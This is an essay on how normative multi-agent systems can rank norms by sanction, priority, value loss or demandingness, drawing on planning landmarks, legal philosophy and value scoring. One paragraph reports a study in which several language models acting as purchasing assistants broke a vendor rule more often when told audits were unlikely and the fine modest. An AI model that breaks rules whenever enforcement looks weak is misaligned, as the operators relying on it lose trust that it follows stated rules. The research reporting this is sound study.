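# Ranking norms by strength in normative multi-agent systems: sanctions, priorities, values and necessary steps

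## What a norm is and what can make one stronger than another

A normative multi-agent system is a group of agents that act under explicit rules, called norms. The agents may be programs, robots or people, as long as they choose their own actions. A norm obliges, forbids or permits an agent to do something in stated circumstances. Designers use norms for much the same reason that human societies do, to get orderly behaviour from individuals whom nobody controls directly. Most formal work on norms treats them as equally strong. In practice some norms matter far more than others, and software that doesn't account for these differences will give bad advice.

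Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2018) encountered this problem in *What should I do?* while designing behaviour support software, such as an app that reminds someone to take an umbrella or a pill. Their method derives norms from a user's activities and values, where a value is something the person holds important, such as safety or punctuality. For the activity "prepare for driving", it produces five norms: the driver should find the car keys, may take sunglasses, should take them in bright sun, should not take them when running late, and should take them when it is sunny and the driver is running late. They observe that a driver who ignores the norm about lateness might lose a minute, while one who ignores the norm about the keys will not arrive at all. Yet their system represents both as plain norms and does not record this difference.

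They named two possible remedies, sanctions and a ranking by priority, but built neither. Their model of the activity marks finding the keys as a necessary step, meaning the larger activity cannot succeed without it, but their method drops the mark when it turns the step into a norm. Keeping the mark would not have solved the whole problem, because some steps that are helpful but not necessary for a drive matter more than others.

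### The parts of a norm

Tielman and colleagues write the two norms like this:

- ⟨obligation, e, prepForDriving, findCarKeys, ∅⟩
- ⟨prohibition, e, prepForDriving, sunglasses, {late}⟩

The slots contain the kind of norm, the person, the activity during which the norm applies, the action, and the circumstances that must hold. The keys norm has an empty set of circumstances because it always applies. These slots are close to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's list of the parts of a complete prescription. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) summarises that list as who does what, in what circumstances, and with what force (obligatory, permitted or prohibited).

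The norms here lack a deadline and a penalty, both of which other systems include. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues attach deadlines to prohibitions in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*. Obligations need deadlines even more, because without one there is no point at which an unmet obligation counts as violated.

An obligation requires an action, a prohibition forbids it, and a permission allows an agent to do it or not. An agent violates a norm by doing what it forbids, or by not doing what it requires by the deadline. A permission can't be violated, so a driver who is permitted to take sunglasses does nothing wrong by taking them or leaving them behind. An omission is a step left out, by accident or on purpose, and it is a violation only if a norm required the step.

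Norms conflict when fulfilling one means violating another. For a late driver in bright sun, one norm favours sunglasses and another opposes them. The fifth norm on the list resolves this conflict, because in this system a more specific norm overrules a more general one about the same action. This rule does not rank norms about sunglasses against norms about keys.

Von Wright also had a separate category for statements about what a person must do to reach a given end, which he called technical rules. The keys norm looks a lot like one of these, because the driver needs the keys to start the car and no authority commands the driver to find them.

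### Punishing violations and preventing them

A railway can let people board without a ticket and fine those an inspector catches. The fine is a sanction, a penalty that someone imposes on an agent for a violation. Alternatively, the railway can block the platform with a barrier that opens only for a valid ticket. This is regimentation, which makes the violation impossible instead of punishing it. The distinction is not sharp in practice, because a real barrier prevents most violations but not all. As Andrighetto and colleagues point out, a determined passenger can break it.

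Regimentation also suits prohibitions much better than obligations. A system can block an action, but it generally can't make an autonomous agent perform one, so it has to reward the action or punish its absence instead. AMELI, which runs electronic institutions (programs that enforce the rules of, say, an auction), regiments every norm, while the programming language 2OPL lets the designer choose between regimentation and sanctions. Sanctions on AI agents need not involve money. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents can report one another, and an agent that the system removes after a report earns nothing from then on.

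Breaking a fully regimented norm is not among an agent's available actions, so the agent never weighs that norm against anything else. Ranking by strength therefore matters for the norms that an agent can break.

### Four meanings of "stronger"

Calling one norm stronger than another could mean that breaking the first brings a heavier penalty, that the first takes priority when the two conflict, that breaking it destroys more of something good, or that it demands more. Papers on norms use "stronger" in all these ways, and a ranking in one sense can be useless or reversed in another.

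The penalty for breaking a norm is the easiest source of its strength to change. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) describes a mechanism that revises norms at runtime by changing their sanctions. But an enforcer adds the penalty to a norm, and the norm can exist without it. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) leaves sanctions out of its definition of a norm because a community might follow a norm so reliably that it never has to punish anyone.

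Adding a penalty can even weaken a norm. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants under an environmental rule that purchases over $1,000 must go to certified vendors, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time. The other seven complied less than before, and compliance fell sharply for two of them, from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B.

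A norm can take precedence over another even if breaking it carries no penalty. A priority ordering determines which of two norms prevails when they conflict, and the grounds may have nothing to do with consequences, as when a later statute overrides an earlier one. Such an ordering applies only when norms conflict. The keys norm and the norm against sunglasses don't, because a late driver can fulfil both by picking up the keys and leaving the glasses on the table. Ranking the keys norm higher would therefore have no effect in the case that made Tielman and colleagues want an ordering, unless the software also used the ordering for something else, such as deciding which omission deserves an alarm.

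They had noticed a difference in loss. One violation wastes a minute and the other ruins the trip, though the story has no inspector and no conflict. Loss is difficult to use because somebody has to decide which goods count and how to measure them. Tielman and colleagues suggest that a priority ranking could draw on how much an action promotes or harms the user's values. Precedence would then follow from loss, but a designer could reasonably choose otherwise.

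The remaining meaning, more demanding content, has the cleanest definition of the four. Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2017), in *KONT*, wanted to compare sets of hospital rules. Each of their norms links two parties and has a condition that brings it into force and a content that it authorises, requires or forbids. They call one norm stronger than another if both are of the same type, link the same parties in the same roles, and meet two tests:

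- whenever the weaker norm is in force, the stronger one is too;
- whenever the agent satisfies the stronger norm, it satisfies the weaker one too.

A rule that always forbids physicians from disclosing a patient's health information or consulting a colleague about it is stronger than one that forbids only disclosure, and only outside emergencies. The first rule applies whenever the second does, and a physician who obeys the first also obeys the second. Prohibitions become stronger as they forbid more acts, and commitments, the counterpart of obligations in this framework, become stronger as they require more acts together.

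The relation is a partial order, so many pairs of norms have no ranking. "Find the car keys" and "don't take sunglasses" are of different types, so the definition doesn't apply to them. "Find the car keys" and "take sunglasses" are both obligations, but they are also unranked because doing one doesn't amount to doing the other.

The relation also does not track importance. A ban on humming and whistling in the ward is stronger than a ban on humming, but it would be odd to give either much weight when a patient needs surgery. Demanding rules can also do harm. In a simulated medical emergency, Kafalı and colleagues found that a strict set of rules, under which outside physicians could not operate, supported 5 of 48 surgical procedures, against 35 under a relaxed set. The relaxed set scored lower on safety, with 0.14 against 1.00 on a measure that falls as outside physicians do more of the work.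 These are heuristic scores on a toy hospital, so the exact values mean little. Kafalı and colleagues note that sanctions would add another dimension to their comparison, which suggests that the relation measures something other than sanctions. From here on, norm strength refers to penalty, precedence or loss, not to how much a norm demands.

### How people grade norms

Ranking norms by strength assumes that norms come in degrees. Deontic logic, the standard logic of norms, has a single operator each for obligation, prohibition and permission, so it does not distinguish stronger norms from weaker ones. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), the psychologist Bertram Malle studied the words people use to teach each other norms, to test whether English speakers nevertheless grade them.

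In his first study, Malle recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant ordered 23 terms by strength, either terms of prohibition such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden" or terms of obligation such as "expected" and "required". The orderings had a good deal in common, which suggests that the terms are not loose synonyms. The correlation between one person's ordering and the group's averaged 0.76 for prohibitions and 0.60 for obligations. Malle also reports 0.88 and 0.69 after dropping nine people whose orderings ran against the group's, but removing dissenters is bound to raise a measure of agreement, so the lower figures are safer to use. He ran the same analysis on earlier data in which people judged how good or bad various acts were, and got 0.72 for bad acts and 0.68 for good ones. People seem to agree about the strength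 of these terms roughly as well as they agree about the morality of actions.

Ranking forces people to put terms in order, so in the second study 393 people rated them from 1 to 10 instead. The average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the average ranks from the first study. Some terms appeared in two lists rated by different people, and their average ratings differed by only 0.09 points between the lists. The third study asked 202 people to imagine learning the norms of a new community. Agreement dropped to 0.68 for prohibitions and 0.57 for obligations, but the prohibitions still separated into five levels.

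For the fourth study Malle analysed 190 people who first ranked and then rated eight terms, on a scale from 1 to 11. He kept the terms whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap in either task:

| Prohibition | Mean rating | Obligation | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| frowned upon | 4.25 | suggested | 5.36 |
| objectionable | 5.89 | encouraged | 6.31 |
| unacceptable | 7.31 | called for | 7.31 |
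| barred | 9.47 | expected | 8.87 |
| forbidden | 10.58 | required | 10.30 |

Malle gives two reasons not to copy these numbers straight into an agent. He doesn't know whether the distances between the numbers are meaningful or only their order is, and if only the order is, adding up violations is meaningless. His participants also judged bare phrases ("doing this is barred") with no action attached, so the studies don't show whether an "unacceptable" act in one area of life outranks an "objectionable" one in another.

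It is also unclear which kind of strength the words express. Participants in the last study rated how strongly a community wants or deters a behaviour. Malle expects these ratings to predict how wrong a violation seems and how harsh the sanction should be, though none of the four studies tests this. Malle, Bello and Scheutz had already proposed that agents use the same quantity to settle conflicts. Ordinary language may well combine loss, penalty and precedence into a single impression of seriousness. Someone building an agent has to separate the three, because the agent must determine whether "forbidden" is a reason to fine, to yield or to sound an alarm.

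### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Engineers have used a coarser scale for decades. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), widely known as RFC 2119, defines a few capitalised words for use in internet standards documents. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, but anyone who does so has to understand and weigh the full implications first. MAY marks an item as optional. MUST NOT and SHOULD NOT work the same way for prohibitions. ISO 29148, the international standard for software requirements, has a similar scale of "shall", "should" and "may" (*ReqSeek*, 2026).

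The scale grades norms by how readily a departure from them can be excused. On the driver's list, "find the car keys" would be a MUST and "take sunglasses in bright sun" a SHOULD, a distinction the plain norms did not make. Bradner also told authors to use these words sparingly, and only for requirements that products need in order to work together or that limit potentially harmful behaviour. But the scale attaches no penalty to violations and provides no way to choose between two MUSTs that conflict.

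RFC 2119 keywords, such as MUST and SHOULD, can have little effect on their own. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) rewrote business procedures for language-model agents in RFC 2119 style, and the success rate of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, rose from 61% to 83% across 12 kinds of work. But the rewritten procedures also specified which tool to use at each step, the decision thresholds and how to handle edge cases. In early experiments that added only the keywords, the improvement was negligible.

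## Separating necessary steps from helpful ones

Tielman and colleagues separate necessary actions from helpful ones before any norms exist. They describe an activity as a small tree, in which the activity, such as preparing to drive, is the parent and the actions that belong to it are its children. A link means that the child is part of the parent, as taking sunglasses can be part of preparing to drive. Larger trees can describe everyday behaviour on many levels, but Tielman and colleagues use only two because their method considers one activity and its parts at a time. A black link marks a child as necessary, so the link to "find car keys" is black and the link to "take sunglasses" is not.

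If a child action is not marked as necessary, the method uses the user's values to determine whether to oblige, permit or forbid it, and circumstances such as bright sun can change the result. A necessary child gets a single norm, an obligation with an empty set of circumstances. This holds even if the step harms the user's values, because the parent activity has to include it.

The obligation also cannot be overridden, because only a more specific norm about the same action could override it, and the method never produces one for a necessary child.

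A year later, Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2019) published a shorter account of the method, *Deriving Norms from Actions, Values, and Context*. They still record which parts are necessary, but they give one rule for all parts: a part is obligatory if its values add up to more than zero, permitted if they add up to exactly zero, and prohibited if they add up to less. Read literally, this would make finding the keys optional for a user who had attached no value to it. A programmer who worked from this paper alone could build an app that advises people to leave without their keys. The paper is a brief outline, so Tielman and colleagues may have dropped the special rule to save space.

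### When the activity isn't worth it

The unconditional obligation is right as long as the user should be driving at all. Suppose the keys are at a friend's house, the pavements are icy, and the point of the drive is to return a library book. Fetching the keys harms safety by 5 on the user's scale, and returning the book promotes punctuality by 1. It would be sensible to leave the book until tomorrow, but the app would tell the user to fetch the keys, because the −5 doesn't enter the calculation. It also couldn't recommend staying at home, because every norm it derives is about a part of the activity and presupposes the activity itself.

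Adding levels to the tree helps only partly. If "drive to the library" were an optional part of "run errands", the method could prohibit the drive when the drive's values added up to less than zero. But the method doesn't count a child's drawbacks in its parent's score, so somebody would have to include the icy walk in the drive's score by hand.

One repair is to add the scores of the necessary children to the score of the parent and compare the total with the best alternative. Here the total is −4 and staying at home scores 0, so the app should suggest staying at home and drop the norm about the keys. The repair works only if amounts of safety and punctuality can be added. Tielman and colleagues also make that assumption, and admit it isn't trivial.

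### Deleting a step to see whether it was needed

Somebody has to decide which links mark necessary steps. Tielman and colleagues suggest that the software could learn about actions by asking users about their habits, but a habitual step isn't always a necessary one. A person who has worn sunglasses on every drive for ten years may well say that driving requires them.

A better test is to delete the step and check whether any plan still reaches the goal. This takes more information than the tree contains, because the test depends on what each action requires and what it changes. Automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, has a standard notation for this called STRIPS. A state is a set of facts. Each action *a* has a list of preconditions, pre(*a*), a list of facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and a list of facts that it makes false, del(*a*). An agent can carry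 out the action in a state *s* only if *s* contains all the preconditions, and the new state is then

(*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*)

A planning task consists of a set of actions *A*, an initial state *I* and a set of goal facts *G*. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from *I* to a state containing everything in *G*. A simple version of the drive needs three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
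|---|---|---|---|
| find car keys | at home | have keys | nothing |
| take sunglasses | at home | have sunglasses | nothing |
| drive to work | at home, have keys | at work | at home |

The driver starts at home and the goal is to be at work. The step "find car keys" is necessary because no other action makes "have keys" true, and without keys the driver can't carry out "drive to work", so no plan succeeds. If "take sunglasses" is removed, the driver can still find the keys and drive to work, so that step isn't necessary. This test doesn't show that taking sunglasses helps, since removing "hum a tune" would also leave the goal within reach.

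In planning research, an action landmark is an action that every plan for a task contains. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) defines a landmark as a fact that is true at some point during every plan that solves the task. Later researchers extended the term to actions.

The definition of a landmark fails when the task has no solution. If there are no plans, it is trivially true that every plan contains any given fact, so every fact is a landmark. The deletion test has the same flaw. If the car's battery is flat, the driver can't reach work with or without sunglasses, so the test wrongly classifies the sunglasses as necessary. Software should therefore check that the task has a solution before deleting steps.

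Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, though perhaps over a very long time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no fast general method for solving them is known. A single plan that omits a step shows that the step isn't necessary, but proving that it is necessary means ruling out every plan without it. A task with *n* facts has up to 2ⁿ states. Twelve facts give at most 4,096 states, which a phone can search almost instantly, while sixty facts can give more than a billion billion.

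For larger tasks Hoffmann and colleagues use a relaxed test. To check a fact *L* that is neither true at the start nor a goal, they remove every action that makes *L* true, and they empty the delete lists of the actions that remain:

*A*_L = {(pre(*a*), add(*a*), ∅) : *a* ∈ *A*, *L* ∉ add(*a*)}

In the relaxed task, a fact that becomes true stays true. An algorithm can start from the initial facts, add everything that the applicable actions make true, and repeat until it has all the goals or a round adds nothing new. This is fast because the number of rounds can't much exceed the number of facts. If it stops without reaching all the goals, *L* is a landmark, because goals that can't be reached even when facts stay true can't be reached in the real task either.

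The relaxed test never labels an optional fact a landmark, but it misses some real ones. Suppose a driver has one €20 note and has to buy petrol and pay for parking, which cost €20 each. The driver can't spend the same note twice, so has to get another from a cash machine. In the relaxed task the driver can reuse the note and reach both goals without the machine, so the test misses this necessary step. An agent that relied on the test to warn about forgotten steps would give no false warnings, provided its list of actions was right, but would sometimes fail to give a warning that was needed. For a household-sized task, the designer can run the exact test on any facts the relaxed test didn't confirm.

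Hoffmann and colleagues avoid checking every fact this way by working backwards from the goals. They look at the earliest actions that could achieve each goal and collect the preconditions that those actions share. This shortcut sometimes produces the wrong fact. On one of their maps, a traveller can go from A to D through E, or by a longer route through B and C. The shortcut covers only the quick route, so it produces "at E" as a candidate landmark. The relaxed test then rules it out, because the traveller can still arrive through B and C. Asking users about their habits can lead to the same mistake, with no second test to correct it.

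Landmarks can also supply the deadlines that obligations need. Hoffmann and colleagues call the order of two facts necessary if the earlier one must be true immediately before the later one becomes true. "Have keys" has this relation to "at work", so the driver must have the keys by the moment of departure. Other orders only save effort. A driver who locks the front door before finding the car keys has to unlock it, go back in and lock it again. Hoffmann and colleagues call finding the keys first a reasonable order, and warn that plans need not follow such orders. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, a planner that had to obey them would find no solution, so an agent shouldn't turn reasonable orders into obligations.

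Landmarks were developed to speed up planning by giving a planner intermediate goals. In tests on eight kinds of planning problem, they consistently made the planner FF faster and helped a second planner, LPG, in about half of them, though the plans were usually slightly longer. The tests did not measure whether landmarks make good norms. The case for using them as norms rests on their definition, which matches what "necessary step" ought to mean.

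### Spare keys, low batteries and bad odds

Suppose a neighbour has a spare key. The driver can now search the drawer or ask the neighbour, and neither action is necessary because the other remains available. An agent that tested actions only one at a time would classify both as optional. The driver could then skip both without violating any norm, and the car would stay locked.

"Have keys" is still a landmark, which is a good reason to write the norm about the fact instead of the action. Removing all the actions that could make the fact true tests whether the driver needs at least one of them.

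Tielman and colleagues use a separate kind of tree for alternatives, in which each child is a different way of doing the parent action. A designer could make "get the keys" a necessary part of preparing to drive, then list taking them from the drawer and asking the neighbour as alternatives. Their method would oblige the user to choose the alternative with the highest value score and forbid the other. If the drawer scored higher but turned out to be empty, the user would still be forbidden to ask the neighbour unless someone had added "drawer empty" as a circumstance that changes the scores.

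Whether a step is necessary also depends on the starting point. A driver who is already holding the keys doesn't need to find them, and an electric car needs charging only when its battery is low. The tree cannot express this, because a necessary child always gets an empty set of circumstances. The landmark test starts from the initial state, so an app can run it again each morning. A norm about a fact also requires nothing of a driver for whom the fact is already true.

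The choice of goal matters just as much. Keys are necessary for driving to work, but not for getting to work if there is a bus. Running the test with the broader goal is another way to discover that the user doesn't have to drive, but only if the bus is on the list of actions. If the designer forgot the bus, even the exact test will classify the keys as necessary, because it covers only the actions in the model.

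So far every action has worked as described. In practice, leaving out a step often makes success less likely without making it impossible. A designer can grade this. Let *p* be the best chance of reaching the goal with every action available, and *p*₋ₐ the best chance without action *a*. The degree to which *a* is necessary is then

*N*(*a*) = 1 − *p*₋ₐ / *p*

*N* is 1 if the goal cannot be reached without the action and 0 if the action makes no difference. Suppose a driver going to an unfamiliar address has a 0.95 chance of arriving on time. The chance falls to 0 without the keys, so *N* is 1. It falls to 0.57 if the driver doesn't charge the phone that gives directions, so *N* is 0.4. It falls to 0.94 without sunglasses, so *N* is about 0.01.

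This scale has no natural point where "helpful" becomes "necessary". A one per cent loss matters little on the way to a picnic but a lot on the way to a transplant operation. *N* is also too low for things that back each other up. If there is a paper map in the car, *N* is close to 0 for the phone and for the map, though a driver who leaves both behind will probably get lost. As with the spare key, the designer has to test the two together. Finally, *N* measures only the chance of arriving, and driving into low sun can make the whole trip miserable without lowering that chance.

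### "Must" and "ought"

In the planning model, the keys are just a precondition, so it is fair to ask why a precondition would be called a norm. Von Wright addresses this in *On Norms In General*, the first chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963). He calls technical rules "technical norms" and contrasts them with prescriptions, which an authority gives to others and backs with a threat of punishment. His example of a technical norm is that if you want to make a hut habitable, you ought to heat it.

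The technical norm presupposes the factual statement that the hut won't be habitable unless someone heats it. Von Wright called a statement that one thing is a necessary condition of another "anankastic". The statement about the hut is true or false whether or not anybody wants to live there. He thought it was a mistake to equate the norm with this statement, because the norm is addressed to someone who wants to make the hut habitable. He regarded the norm as neither descriptive nor prescriptive.

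A person who wants to make a hut habitable and knows that this requires heating it can conclude "I ought to heat it". Von Wright called this a practical inference. He doubted that the conclusion was a prescription, because the person would be giving the order to himself.

The deletion test establishes the anankastic statement that the user must find the car keys in order to drive. The user's wish to drive turns this statement into a norm, which lapses if the user no longer wants to drive. An agent that stores "find the car keys" as an ordinary obligation must also record the wish behind it, or it will keep reminding a user who has decided to take the bus.

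Von Wright used "ought" and "must" interchangeably in his examples. The linguists Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou separate them in *How to Say Ought in Foreign* (2008). If a tunnel and a bridge both lead to the airport, a traveller need not take the tunnel, but it may be true that they ought to. On their analysis, "must" means that every way of reaching the goal includes the step, while "ought" means that all the best ways do. They also found that many languages form their word for "ought" by adding the endings used for hypothetical situations to their word for "must", as French does with *devrait*.

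By this standard, the driver must find the keys and ought to take the sunglasses. The deletion test can settle only "must" claims. "Ought" claims also require a criterion for the best way to drive, such as comfort or speed, and planning a route to work doesn't provide one.

### Is failure a penalty?

Tielman and colleagues suggested sanctions as one way to record the difference between the two norms. The missed drive could then be seen as the penalty for forgetting the keys. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued against a similar view of invalid wills in *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Under the English Wills Act of 1837, a will without two witnesses is a nullity, meaning that it has no legal effect. John Austin held that laws are commands backed by threats, and his followers argued that nullity is a sanction, which moves people to find witnesses just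 as the thought of prison moves them to obey the criminal law.

Hart pointed out that nullity isn't always unwelcome. Someone who signed a contract while under age may be delighted to learn that it isn't binding. Unlike a criminal penalty, nullity also isn't meant to discourage conduct. Lawmakers don't enforce informal promises, but they have no wish to stop people from making them. Hart thought that seeing nullity as a penalty is like supposing that the scoring rules of a game exist to get rid of every move except scoring.

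Hart's main argument is about what remains of a rule when its consequence is removed. Without the prison sentence, the law against assault is still an intelligible rule that people shouldn't assault each other. But if nullity is removed from the rule about witnesses, a will is valid with or without them, and no rule remains. In *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences*, Kramer admires Hart's case for distinguishing laws that confer powers, such as the power to make a will, from commands, though he thinks Hart sometimes lost sight of such laws.

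The argument fits the keys well, because nobody would need to find them if the car started without them. A designer would be wrong to record the missed drive as a fine of, say, 100. An enforcer can raise, lower or waive a fine, and an agent can decide that breaking the rule is worth the money, but a driver without the keys cannot drive by paying the fine.

The case against Hart is stronger for requirements that people have created. In *The Place of Sanctions in Professor H.L.A. Hart's Concept of Law*, Kanowitz (1966) describes a buyer and a seller who agree orally on the sale of some land for $10,000. The seller backs out, and the court refuses to help the buyer because the law requires such agreements to be in writing. If the buyer moves in anyway, the state will remove him by force. Kanowitz complains that Hart looks only at the people who benefit by following such rules. He argues that,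 from the buyer's side, the law may just as well be imposing a duty to put the agreement in writing and punishing those who don't.

He adds that before there were courts, people could make bargains and enforce them violently. A legal system takes that option away and then refuses to help those who used the wrong form. Compared with the time before courts, the buyer has lost the ability to enforce his bargain, which makes nullity look much more like a penalty.

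Stith (2008), in *Punishment, Invalidation, and Nonvalidation*, accepts that nullity is not usually a separate penalty but argues that it can control people just as effectively. He imagines a captain who wants to stop a sergeant from ordering an exhausted private on a hike. If the captain forbids the order and threatens punishment, the sergeant can still give it, and the private has to obey. If the captain instead removes the sergeant's power to give the order, the private can ignore it, and nobody gets punished. Stith compares removing this power to putting a force field around the forbidden tree in Eden. This is in effect regimentation, achieved by withholding legal force instead of blocking an action.

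Stith also thinks that Hart confused striking something down with declining to recognise it. When a court declares a tax invalid, it is controlling the government that passed the tax. Hart's account is better suited to a court that ignores an informal promise, since the court may be leaving the parties to sort things out for themselves.

Both sides can be right, because some necessary steps are meant to enforce a norm and others are not. Nobody designed cars to need keys so that drivers would go and find them. But the designer of an online auction may well ignore bids from unregistered agents to make them register, and registration is then both a necessary step and a means of enforcement. Even so, a fine of 100 takes the same amount from every agent that pays it, while an agent whose bid is ignored loses only what it would have gained from the auction.

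### Necessary for something trivial

The deletion test correctly classifies a corkscrew as necessary when it is the only way to open a bottle of wine, and a seat belt as unnecessary for reaching a destination. An agent that ranked every necessary step above every helpful one would therefore give the corkscrew priority over the seat belt, even though going without the wine would probably do little harm and a driver who leaves off the seat belt can die.

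Whether a step is necessary does determine how to calculate the loss from omitting it. For a necessary step, the loss is the whole value of the activity minus the value of the best alternative. If the wine is worth 3 to the host and juice worth 2 is available, forgetting the corkscrew loses the host 1. For a helpful step, the loss is the difference in value between the activity with the step and without it. For the seat belt, that is a small chance of a crash multiplied by an enormous harm, which can easily exceed 1.

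How much a necessary step matters can also depend on a higher-level goal. If the keys are necessary for driving, and driving is the only way to reach a hospital, then the keys are necessary for reaching the hospital. Forgetting them matters much less on a trip to buy ice cream, though the tree for "prepare for driving" is the same in both cases.

Tielman and colleagues want software that calls the doctor only if the medicine a user forgot was crucial. In a tree for "take the morning pills", every pill is a necessary part of the activity, so the vitamin tablet and the heart medicine both get a black link. To call only when the forgotten medicine was crucial, the software needs information about what each pill does for the patient.

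## Scoring and ranking norms by the values they promote

Software needs data on how much good each pill does to tell heart medicine from a vitamin tablet. Tielman and colleagues store this kind of data as numbers that link actions to values. A positive number means the action promotes the value, a negative number means it harms the value, and a missing number counts as zero. With a small change, their method could use these numbers to rank norms as well as derive them.

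Circumstances can change the numbers. Tielman and colleagues describe John, who has a bad back and a support agent that discourages him from carrying things he doesn't need, such as an umbrella. Taking the umbrella scores −1 for health. Then John goes out without it, walks through the rain and catches a cold. To prevent a repeat, the designer can add an adjustment:

⟨rain, takingUmbrella, health, +3⟩

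When it rains, the umbrella now scores −1 + 3 = 2 for health, and the agent tells John to take it.

### Deriving the sunglasses norms

The method adds up the value numbers for each helpful step and creates an obligation if the total is positive, a permission if it is zero and a prohibition if it is negative. Necessary steps skip this calculation. The method first computes the total without any circumstances, then with each circumstance alone, then with each pair, and so on. It adds a new norm only when the total's sign differs from the one behind a less specific norm, since otherwise the new norm would change nothing.

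Suppose that taking sunglasses promotes safety by 1 and harms punctuality by 1, because the driver has to look for them. Bright sun adds 2 to the safety score, and running late takes another 1 off the punctuality score. These illustrative numbers give four totals:

| Circumstances | Safety | Punctuality | Total | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | +1 | −1 | 0 | may take sunglasses |
| bright sun | +3 | −1 | +2 | take sunglasses |
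| running late | +1 | −2 | −1 | don't take sunglasses |
| both | +3 | −2 | +1 | take sunglasses |

With the obligation to find the keys, these rows make up the five driving norms.

Taken literally, the 2018 formula adds each adjustment to every value number of the action, although an adjustment concerns only one value. With two values, bright sun would count twice. This doesn't change the signs in the table, but it would change others. For example, a step that scores −2 for safety and −1 for comfort, with an adjustment of +2 for safety, should total −1. The literal formula gives +1, so the app would require a step that it should forbid.

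### What the sign leaves out

A total of 0.1 and a total of 10 both produce a plain obligation. The size of the numbers affects which norm the driver gets, but the method then discards the size, so the finished norms all look equally strong.

The simplest repair is to store the total with the norm and use its absolute value as the norm's strength, which is then the loss from violating the norm. A driver who forgets the sunglasses in bright sun loses 2, and one who takes them when late loses 1. The keys norm has no total, but its loss can be measured on the same scale. If the drive is worth 8 and the best alternative, the bus, is worth 3, a driver who forgets the keys loses 5. An app limited to one interruption before a drive should therefore use it to remind the driver about the keys.

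A stored total can be misleading, though. Suppose fresh snow reflects the sun and adds another 4 to the safety score. The total on a sunny day rises from 2 to 6, but its sign stays the same, so the method adds no norm and the stored strength remains 2. The app should recalculate the total whenever it compares norms.

When choosing between alternatives, such as two routes to the doctor, the user must take the one with the highest total and is forbidden to take the rest, as with the two ways of getting the keys. If several routes tie for the highest total, Tielman and colleagues let the user take any of them. In the example from their 2019 paper, route A normally promotes safety by 2, but late at night an adjustment of −5 lowers this to −3. If route B always scores 1, the user must take A by day and B late at night.

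This rule also discards size. If three routes score 5, 4.9 and −20, the user gets equally firm prohibitions against the second and the third, although the second scores only 0.1 less than the best route and the third scores 25 less. When choosing between alternatives, this gap is a better measure of a prohibition's strength than the route's own total. Taking a route that scores 4.9 is a slight mistake if the best one scores 5, but a serious one if the best scores 50.

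### From ranked values to ranked norms

Many people could say that safety matters more to them than comfort, but few could say that sunglasses promote safety by exactly 1. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, ask only for the ranking. Their method helps an authority choose which of many proposed regulations to adopt. It assumes that society ranks its values from *v*₁, the most important, to *v*ₙ, with no ties, and gives each value a utility of 1 plus the utilities of all the values below it:

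*u*(*v*ᵢ) = 1 + *u*(*v*ᵢ₊₁) + … + *u*(*v*ₙ)

Three values get utilities of 4, 2 and 1, from highest-ranked to lowest, and each value added at the top gets twice the utility of the one below it. A norm's support score is the sum of the utilities of the values it supports, and the score of a set of norms is the sum of its members' scores.

They illustrate this with rules for a border at an airport:

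1. All passengers may cross without doing anything further.
2. All passengers must register their passports.
3. All passengers must fill in a form.
4. Local passengers must fill in a form.
5. Visitors must fill in a form.

The first norm supports free movement and the other four support safety. If society prefers free movement, the first norm scores 2 and each of the others scores 1. The authority can't adopt all five. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues treat norm 1 as incompatible with norms 2 and 3, and norms 2 and 3 as substitutes for each other. Norm 3 already covers norms 4 and 5, so it can't be combined with either. Norms 4 and 5 can't be combined with each other because together they amount to norm 3. Two of the remaining sets share the highest score, 3. Both include free crossing, one with a form for locals and the other with a form for visitors.

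This recommendation is strange, since passengers who may cross without doing anything further shouldn't have to fill in a form. It arises because the list of incompatible norms pairs free crossing with the form for everybody but not with the partial forms. If the authority adds the missing pairs, free crossing must be chosen alone, with a score of 2. Passport registration plus one partial form also scores 2, so the method produces a tie even though society prefers free movement.

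The tie arises because the score counts a value once for every norm that supports it. Two safety norms therefore equal one norm for free movement, and three would outweigh it. The doubled utilities make a value outweigh all those below it only if each lower value counts once. An authority that wants free movement to win regardless of the number of safety norms needs a different formula.

Adding a norm to a set always raises the set's score by at least 1, because every norm in this method supports at least one value and every value has a utility of at least 1. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues prove this property, which they call monotonicity. The score alone can therefore never show that a set has too many norms. For example, passport registration gets a point for safety and loses nothing for hindering free movement, because the method has no negative numbers.

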